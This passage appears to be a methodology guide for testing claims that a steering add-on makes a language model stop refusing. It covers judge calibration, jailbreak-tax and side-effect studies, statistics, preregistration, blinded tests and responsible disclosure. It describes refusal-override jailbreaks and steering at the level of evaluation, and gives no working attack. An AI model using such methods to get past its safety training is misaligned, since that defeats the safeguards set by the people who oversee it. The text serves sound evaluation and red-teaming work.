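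Adding more judges may not help. For several kinds of request, the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

Judges can do much better with clear instructions and a suitable task. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to requests that breach research ethics, gave its judges and three human raters the same decision rubric. GPT-5.5 agreed with the human majority on 90.8% of 997 replies, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.5% of the 973 it scored. Agreement was lowest for requests with a hidden purpose. Results vary so much across these audits that a judge's record on one set of replies is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, so each test of an add-on needs its own check against human raters.

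### The limits of human scoring

Human raters also disagree, mostly about partial answers. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) describes 240 deliberately difficult replies that two raters labelled separately and then discussed. Even after discussion, only 132 had a clear label as a refusal or a harmful answer. GPT-4o matched 103 of those 132 labels, or 78%. Sorting every reply into "refused" or "complied" hides the replies in between, so a claimant should report them as a separate category.

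Human raters also score only what they are told to score. The raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether the model was trying to comply, so they could mark malicious code as harmful even if it would never run. Their labels therefore identify on-topic answers, whether or not those answers would work. Raters should not know which replies came from the run with the add-on, because they may otherwise see the result they expect.

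### A judge that failed its calibration

Before relying on a judge, a tester can have people label a sample of replies and set a minimum score for the judge. Luo and colleagues did this for the free-text part of their study of an anti-sycophancy vector. They required a macro-F1 of 0.80, but the judge scored 0.562.

F1 combines precision and recall for one category. If $TP$ is the number of replies the judge correctly put in the category, $FP$ the number it wrongly put there and $FN$ the number it missed, then

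$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the categories' F1 scores, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. If 90 of 100 replies are refusals and 10 are answers, a judge that calls all 100 refusals is right 90% of the time. But its F1 is $180/190\approx0.95$ for refusals and 0 for answers, so its macro-F1 is only about 0.47. The score is low because the judge misses every answer, and answers are what the test is meant to detect.

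Luo and colleagues' judge also had an F1 of 0 on one of the main categories, meaning it labelled no replies in that category correctly. The three human raters agreed almost perfectly, so vague questions were not the cause. The team based its main conclusions about free text on the human ratings and treated the judge's results as descriptive. Without the calibration, they could not have known that the judge's scores were unreliable.

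### Correcting a reported rate for judge errors

A judge's errors matter most when true compliance is rare. Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests, so 1,000 replies contain 50 compliant answers and 950 refusals. The judge detects 90% of the compliant answers (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10% of the refusals as compliant (its false-positive rate).

| | Replies | Flagged by the judge |
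|---|---|---|
| Compliant answers | 50 | 45 |
| Refusals | 950 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 |

The judge reports a compliance rate of 14%, almost three times the true rate, and about two thirds of the replies it flagged are refusals. In general, if $p$ is the true rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-positive rate, the reported rate is

$$r=s\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

and solving for $p$ gives the correction:

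$$p=\frac{r-f}{s-f}=\frac{0.14-0.10}{0.90-0.10}=0.05$$

The tester estimates $s$ and $f$ from a sample of replies that people have labelled. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of steering as a defence for models that take audio input, gives counts for 500 replies. People called 186 of them unsafe, and the judge flagged 183 of those, so $s$ is 98.4%. People called the other 314 safe, but the judge flagged 43, so $f$ is 13.7%. If the same judge gave a compliance rate of 20% in a similar test, the corrected figure would be $(0.20-0.137)/(0.984-0.137)$, or about 7%.

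The correction is accurate only if the estimates of the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate are. In the 14% example, a false-positive rate of 8% would give a corrected rate of 7.3%, and one of 12% would give 2.6%. The correction also becomes unreliable when the judge does little better than chance, because $s-f$ is then near zero. With a sensitivity of 55% and a false-positive rate of 50%, an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes an error of 20 points in the corrected rate.

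The add-on may also change how often the judge is wrong, which would distort a comparison between runs with it off and on. Suppose true compliance stays at 5%, but the add-on makes refusals longer and friendlier, and the judge now mistakes 20% of them for answers. The reported rate rises from 14% to 23.5%, although the model complies as often as before. This worry is realistic, since *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) cites an audit in which the style of a reply changed how often judges missed harmful content. The tester should therefore have people label replies from both runs and correct each run's rate with its own $s$ and $f$.

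### Whether the answers are any good

A perfect judge of compliance would still leave open whether the answers are correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this with questions that have known answers. They made models refuse mathematics or biology questions, applied jailbreaks, and checked the answers that came back. Their measure compares the accuracy of those answers with the accuracy of the original model, which had no reason to refuse:

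$$\text{tax}=\frac{\text{original accuracy}-\text{accuracy after the jailbreak}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

If a model originally solved 90% of the problems and gets 45% of its answers right after the jailbreak, the tax is 50%. Refusals don't count in the second figure, so the tax measures the quality of answers, not how often the model gives them. In the experiments, some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, while others that got past refusals about equally often cut accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. The tax could differ just as much between two add-ons with the same compliance rate.

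*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions and found that stronger models lost less accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed its maximum amount of thinking. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the set that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the set that depended most on recall. The researchers tried ten ways of asking for each jailbreak and kept the best result, so these figures apply to a determined user, and a casual user's losses would be higher. The researchers advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

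In a preliminary test where the model had to act over several steps, some of the jailbreaks caused an average loss of 40%, even in a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful. Of these results, this one is closest to the fourth outcome, a completed act, and it suggests that good answers to exam questions don't guarantee success at longer tasks. But all these figures come from prompts, and an add-on that changes activations could do more or less damage.

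### Measuring ability at the same strength

Steering can also make a model stop refusing by damaging it so badly that it no longer follows any instructions. Suppose a tester tries a steering vector at four strengths on the cooking model that refuses to give meat recipes. The figures are invented.

| Strength | Meat requests refused | Meat requests with a usable recipe | Vegetarian requests with a usable recipe |
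|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 4% | 95% |
| 2 | 78% | 20% | 93% |
| 4 | 40% | 35% | 68% |
| 8 | 2% | 1% | 3% |

At strength 8 the model almost never refuses, but it has also nearly lost the ability to write recipes. At strength 2 the effect is smaller and looks like a real change in what the model will answer. A seller could combine the 2% from the bottom row with the 93% from the second row and advertise a model that almost never refuses and writes recipes as well as ever. Both numbers would be true, but no single strength produces both. The tester therefore has to measure refusals, correct answers and general ability at the same strength and on the same copy of the model.

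For each behaviour and model, Raj looked for the strength that had the largest effect while keeping the loss on three general-knowledge and reasoning benchmarks within a set limit. He then checked on new questions whether that strength still had its effect and stayed within the limit.

| Allowed loss | Settings that used any steering | Settings that passed both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
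| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

At the strictest limit, the effect on behaviour carried over to new questions in 23 of 24 cases. Most failures at that limit were on the ability check, although Raj notes that some harmless settings may have failed because his statistics were cautious and the limit was so tight.

A seller's statement that "benchmarks are unaffected" covers only the benchmarks the seller ran, and settings that pass those can still reduce other abilities. With the 3-point limit, accuracy on school mathematics problems, which Raj had not used to choose the settings, fell by an average of 10.24 points. The test had only 64 problems, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 settings, so the average is better evidence than any single result.

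Raj's refusal vector also shows why multiple-choice results are weak evidence about refusals in conversation. A judge model scored the strength of refusal in free-text replies from 0 to 4. The average was 2.62 without steering and fell to 2.25 when the vector was subtracted, as intended. But adding the vector, which should have increased refusals, also lowered the average, to 2.51. Raj did not check the judge's scores against human ratings, and the test had only 24 prompts per model. In seven cases, subtracting the vector made one model write without stopping, and he excluded those cases from the scoring. A keyword search might have counted such replies as successful overrides.

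### Side effects on unrelated behaviour

A vector can leave a model's general ability intact and still change many behaviours besides the one it is named for. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each and scored the replies for 67, using only strengths at which the text stayed readable. In 33% to 50% of the pairs they tested, steering towards one behaviour changed the score for the other, which is roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical side effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, but random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007 points.

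About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which replies became either more elaborate or more terse. In a refusal test, a vector that mainly makes a model wordier could turn a one-line refusal into three paragraphs about the topic, which a careless judge might score as an answer.

Side effects are also hard to predict from the vectors alone. Li and colleagues found that a vector's effect on harmful requests generally correlated with its overlap with the refusal direction. In Ong and colleagues' three models, that overlap had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusals. The two studies used different models and requests, so neither result is conclusive, but a seller can't use a small overlap to rule out an effect on safety behaviour without also counting refusals.

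*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) compared 23 ways of changing a model's behaviour, including prompts and further training, on two Gemma models. Its 15 measures covered the intended effect, fluency, knowledge, mathematics, refusals, social bias and more. Increasing the strength of a method generally increased both its intended effect and its side effects. Every activation-steering method that had a stronger intended effect than a well-written prompt also had more side effects. For example, Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method, which had beaten the prompts in AxBench, raised the larger model's score for the intended concept by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but with an average loss of 0.12 on the normalised measures of side effects. When the prompts came from a different setting, the intended effect often persisted while relevance and fluency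 got worse.

If an add-on is supposed to change only how a model handles harmful requests, the most useful extra measurements are probably how well the model answers ordinary questions, how well it follows harmless instructions, how fluently it writes, and how often it refuses requests unrelated to the claim.

### Test requests that can do no harm

Testers can study much of this without asking for anything dangerous. They can use harmless requests that a model refuses by mistake, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Ong and colleagues took some of their test prompts from XSTest, a public collection that includes requests of this kind.

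Another method is to give a model a harmless rule, such as refusing mathematics questions, and test whether the add-on overrides it. Nikolić and colleagues set such a rule with either a system prompt or further training. The system prompt made one Llama model refuse 99.6% of mathematics questions but a smaller one only 69.5%, while training made both refuse about 95%. A low starting refusal rate leaves less room for an add-on to show an effect, so the tester should measure that rate before applying the add-on.

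They also found a way to use a model's real safety training. A language model reworded school mathematics problems to include alarming subjects, so that a sum about apples might become a sum about bombs, with the same numbers and the same answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the reworded problems. Odd wording could itself make the problems harder, so the team also made a harmless version of each one, which replaced the alarming terms with unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems whose harmless version the model could solve. If the model then got the alarming version wrong after a jailbreak, the odd wording was unlikely to be the cause.

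| Test material | What it fails to show about dangerous requests |
|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused by mistake | The model may refuse these less firmly than dangerous ones, and the add-on may only be correcting errors |
| A harmless rule in the system prompt | The add-on may outweigh a written instruction without affecting anything the model learned in safety training |
| A harmless rule from further training | A rule about one topic may be easier to override than safety training that covers many |
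| Harmless sums with alarming words | The model may be reacting to the words alone, and a correct sum is no evidence of dangerous knowledge |

The reworded sums are the best single choice for a model that refuses them, because they use real refusals and have answers that anyone can check. Newer models may recognise that the sums are harmless and solve them. The first kind of material also uses real refusals but often has no single correct answer. Answers are easy to check with a rule against mathematics, but such a rule isn't real safety training.

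If an add-on fails a test on harmless material, such as getting a model to break a trained-in rule against mathematics, a seller's claim that it removes any restriction is false. But the add-on might still weaken real safety behaviour. A vector built from refusals of harmful requests might have no effect on the mathematics rule, because the model may handle the two kinds of refusal differently.

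## Repeating the test: sample size, new conditions and independent checks

DeepLatch's maker might claim that its module "reliably" gets one named version of a model to answer at least 95% of the meat-recipe requests it normally refuses, when users ask in English at the start of a chat. A tester can check this claim because it specifies the success rate, requests, model and conversations. "Works every time on any AI" is a much riskier claim because a single failure would refute it, and testers could never run enough successful trials to confirm it.

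A success rate on the requests in a test is also different from the rate on all requests of that kind. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US government's standards agency, calls these "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain because they depend on which questions the tester happened to choose. In an example from ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from a Canadian government department, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, but its score on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%.

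### What 100 successes out of 100 show

Suppose DeepLatch's module works on all 100 requests in a test. If its true failure rate is $f$ and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is

$$(1-f)^{100}$$

For $f=3\%$ this is about 4.8%, so a module that fails three times in a hundred would still get a perfect score in about one test in twenty. By the usual 5% standard, 100 successes rule out failure rates above about 3%. As a rough rule, after $n$ successes without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as $3/n$. The limit is about 14% after 20 successes, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. To support a claim of at least 95% success, the tester needs 59 successes out of 59, or 92 out of 93.

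The formula for the two-by-two test doesn't work here because it contains $p(1-p)$, which is zero when every trial succeeds, so it gives an error of zero. In simulated tests with 100 questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*) found that the 95% intervals from the standard formula for a single rate contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For 100 successes out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 96.3% to 100%.

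*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that if the tester uses the same requests with the add-on off and on, comparing the results request by request usually gives a more precise answer. In the two-by-two test, DeepLatch's module raised the number of answers from 8 to 18 out of 200. Comparing only these totals gives a gain of 5 ± 4.8 percentage points. If the log shows that the model answered the same 8 requests both times and 10 more with the module on, the margin narrows to ± 3.0 points.

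Miller also advises testers to work out the sample size in advance. Without this pairing, they need about 380 requests in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 9%.

### Why 500 paraphrases are not 500 trials

A tester with only ten requests might ask a language model to rewrite each one in 50 ways. But if the module works on one version of "How do I roast a chicken?", it will probably work on most of the others, so the 500 results contain less information than 500 unrelated requests would. An approximate formula for the number of independent trials they are worth is

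$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of trials, $m$ is the number of versions of each request, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results for two versions of the same request. With $\rho=0.5$, the 500 trials give about as much information as 20 independent ones. With $\rho=1$, they give only as much as ten, so even 500 successes would be compatible with failure on about a quarter of all such requests.

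Miller measured this effect on real benchmarks. One contains 250 school mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Allowing for the grouping made the standard error 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions gave only about as much precision as 700 independent ones. In a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error roughly tripled.

The correction needs a reasonable number of groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that the corrected intervals were still unreliable on small data sets, so a tester with ten requests should simply report the result for each request. Several replies to one request also form a group, and the tester should average them before calculating the error. Paraphrases still help show whether an effect depends on the wording.

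### New models and new conversations

The same reasoning applies to the choice of models. If an add-on works on three models picked at random, it could still fail on up to 63% of models by the 5% standard, and sellers rarely pick their models at random. Da Silva and colleagues' results also give little reason to assume that success on one model will carry over to another.

A steering vector made for one model normally has no meaning in another, because the two models' activations differ in size and in what each direction represents. To repeat the test on a different model, the claimant therefore has to build a new vector, so the repeat tests the method for making vectors rather than the original file.

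Conversations also vary, so the tester can change one condition at a time, such as the system prompt, the language or the length of the chat before the request, and report a separate rate for each. An average success rate of 90% over ten conditions might mean that the add-on works 90% of the time in each, or that it always works in nine and never in the tenth.

Even a careful set of test conditions leaves out most real use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very difficult to be sure that results apply much beyond the specific settings tested. Any verdict on an add-on should therefore list those settings.

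### Choosing a setting and testing it on the same requests

Suppose a claimant tries a vector at eight layers and five strengths, which makes 40 combinations, and none of them has any real effect. At the 5% level, each has a 5% chance of appearing to work. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one appears to work is

$$1-0.95^{40}\approx 0.87$$

or 87%. The results for neighbouring layers tend to be similar, so the real chance is probably lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

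Selection also exaggerates the size of an effect. If a model answers 10% of requests whatever the setting, and the claimant tests each of the 40 combinations on a separate set of 50 requests, there is a 63% chance that the best one will score at least 20%. The add-on would then seem to have at least doubled the rate. Reporting the best result from several prompts, judge models or definitions of success exaggerates the effect in the same way.

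One solution is a stricter threshold, which for 40 tests would be 0.125% per test. Choosing one setting and testing it, without changing it, on fresh requests is usually simpler. A useless setting then has only a 5% chance of passing, however many others the claimant tried first. Raj did this with his 109 settings.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives similar advice on behalf of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It suggests using two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. It describes tuning on the final test data as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The advice covers tests of ability and excludes tests of safeguards, but the statistical problem is the same in both.

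The percentages are only a rule of thumb. If a tester has 400 requests and keeps 20% for the final test, a perfect score on those 80 still allows a failure rate of up to 3.7%. All paraphrases of a request should go into the same set. Otherwise, the final test will include requests that the claimant has practically used already.

If the add-on fails and the claimant adjusts it, the final set of test requests is no longer fresh. An outsider can prevent this by writing the requests after the claimant has handed over the finished module. NIST has started a larger programme on the same principle, which tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*).

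### Preregistration

To preregister a test, a team writes down its plan and deposits it in a time-stamped public archive before collecting any data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers this best practice. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, gives a step-by-step procedure in which the team decides on its goals, methods and analysis, registers the plan, and then runs a pilot and the full test. The team can change the plan later, but its final report must explain every change.

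A plan for testing DeepLatch would specify the model, layer and strength, the hash of the module's file, and the source and number of requests. It would also include the scoring rule, the treatment of garbled replies and the result that counts as a failure. The team should also decide in advance when to stop. If it checks the results after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as they look significant, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%.

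Testers also need to set the threshold for passing before they run the test. Luo and colleagues' anti-sycophancy vector failed one comparison at the 1% significance level they had set, but would have passed at the common 5% level.

Preregistration can't prevent every abuse. A time stamp shows when someone filed a plan, but they may already have run the experiment in private. A claimant could also register ten plans and publish only the one that worked. An outside test on new requests protects better against both.

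### A package that another team can run

Another team can repeat a test only if the first team keeps a complete record. For an add-on, the package needs the following.

| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, source, and the hash of every weight file |
| Add-on and code | The module itself, its layer and strength, and the exact version of all the code |
| Inputs | The text and token numbers that entered the model, including the system prompt and template |
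| Sampling settings | Temperature, seeds, length limit, number of attempts, hardware and number format |
| Outputs | Every reply with the add-on off and on, including refusals, garbled text and discarded runs |
| Scoring rules | Instructions for human raters, the judge model's version and prompt, and all labels and exclusions |

The International Network's guidance also recommends labelling each log as debugging, tuning or the final test. Without these labels, a claimant could later describe a failed final run as debugging.

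A second team that has only the outputs and scoring rules can rescore the replies and may find an error like the one in DoLa's original results. If it also has the model and code, it can rerun the test, which may expose mistakes in the recorded results but will repeat any flaw in the design. It needs new requests to find out whether the effect extends beyond the original ones. Testers can't publish a hash to identify the exact version of a hosted model, and nobody can rerun the test once the provider withdraws that version.

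A lower success rate in a repeat test doesn't always contradict the first result. If the first team reports 90 successes out of 100 and the second gets 80 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 20 percentage points. The teams should agree beforehand how large a drop would count as a failed replication.

### Testing a module whose owner keeps it secret

If DeepLatch's maker refuses to hand over the module because it is a trade secret, a verifier can still test whether switching it on changes the replies. The owner installs it on a machine with a switch that the verifier's software controls. For each of 20 requests, the software chooses "on" or "off" at random, starts a new chat and hides the setting. A scorer who has studied labelled examples of both kinds of reply then reads each new reply and guesses whether the module was on.

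Someone who can't tell the difference has a 50% chance of being right each time. The probability of 15 or more correct guesses is

$$\sum_{k=15}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\Big/2^{20}=\frac{21{,}700}{1{,}048{,}576}\approx 2\%$$

The probability of fourteen or more is 5.8%, just above the 5% limit. The verifier should set the pass mark before the test begins.

The scorer should see only the text, because a delay or a change in layout could reveal the setting. The text itself may also reveal it. If the module adds "Restrictions removed" to every reply, the scorer could identify the setting for all 20 replies while the model refuses as often as before. To measure refusals, a separate group of raters who don't know the settings should score the replies for compliance. Having more people guess the settings for the same 20 replies doesn't add independent trials.

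A test with only 20 replies can miss a real effect. A scorer who can identify the setting 70% of the time would get at least 15 right in only 42% of such tests. With 100 replies, 61 correct guesses meet the same 2% standard, and this scorer would reach that number about 98% of the time.

If the module passes, the verifier knows that the switch affects the outputs but, as with a hosted demonstration, not whether it works through an internal route. The layer-by-layer comparison can settle that, but it requires access to the code. The owner could let one person run the comparison under a confidentiality agreement. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a similar arrangement for AI companies' secrets, in which only part of the audit team sees the most sensitive material, on the company's premises. An owner who refuses this too can claim only that the switch affects the outputs.

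### Results too hazardous to publish

If an add-on does weaken a model's handling of dangerous requests, publishing the full package would give the method to people who want to misuse it. ISED advises evaluators to share such methods privately with developers or government institutes, and to give the public only a high-level description of the test.

Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of August 2026, the nonprofit evaluator Transluce generally gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, then waits no more than 60 days before publishing unless both sides agree to wait longer. It handles most weaknesses in safety behaviour case by case, but treats the most severe, such as jailbreaks that work very broadly, as security vulnerabilities. It may withhold details that would mainly help malicious people, especially for open-weight models. This exception matters for internal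 add-ons because no developer can repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Companies' reporting schemes may not cover these findings. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) describes a programme that pays for reports of safety problems in OpenAI's products. A report that hostile text can take control of an AI agent, for example, qualifies only if the problem can be reproduced at least half the time. The public programme excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI periodically runs private programmes that cover them for certain kinds of harm.

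Researchers may also worry about legal action. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs schemes for reporting security flaws, introduced a framework under which participating organisations promise not to take legal action against researchers who test AI systems in good faith. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026), the framework covers only systems that those organisations own or control, so researchers should check that a product is covered before testing it.

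Alternatively, the team can ask a government institute or another third party to repeat the test. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that third-party assessments can help confirm safety claims. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, has published reports independently of the developers on models it tested before release.

The verifier can then publish a verdict while keeping the module, its settings, the requests and the replies private. The verdict should include the model version, the number and general type of requests, the compliance rates with the add-on off and on, the uncertainty in each rate, and whether anyone confirmed an internal change. If the verifier publishes a hash of the sealed package, anyone who later gains access can check that nobody has altered it. The verdict should also state when it stops applying, since *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that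 a change to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

### Whether outsiders can trust the verifier

Readers can't check evidence they aren't allowed to see, so they have to trust the verifier instead of the claimant. UK AISI lists how much to share as an open question, because disclosing methods can help others reproduce a dangerous capability.

A verifier may also have a stake in the result. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that many assessors are small and may depend on money from the companies they assess. Some staff may hold shares in those companies or later take jobs there. Koivula and Tlaie compare this with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. A verifier of an add-on could be biased either way, because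 the seller would want the override confirmed and the model's developer would want to hear that its safety training still worked.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. It also proposes an official body to oversee them. So far, much depends on voluntary promises. In September 2026, six large technology companies pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, but NPR reports that evaluators still have no uniform rules and are in a weak position relative to the companies they assess.

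A verifier can reduce how much readers must take on trust by publishing everything needed to run a harmless version of the test, such as the meat-recipe rule, with the same code and scoring method. Outsiders can then check whether the verifier's procedure works. A second verifier with different funding can repeat the private part. If the two agree, readers have more reason to believe the verdict, but it still deserves less weight than a result anyone can reproduce.
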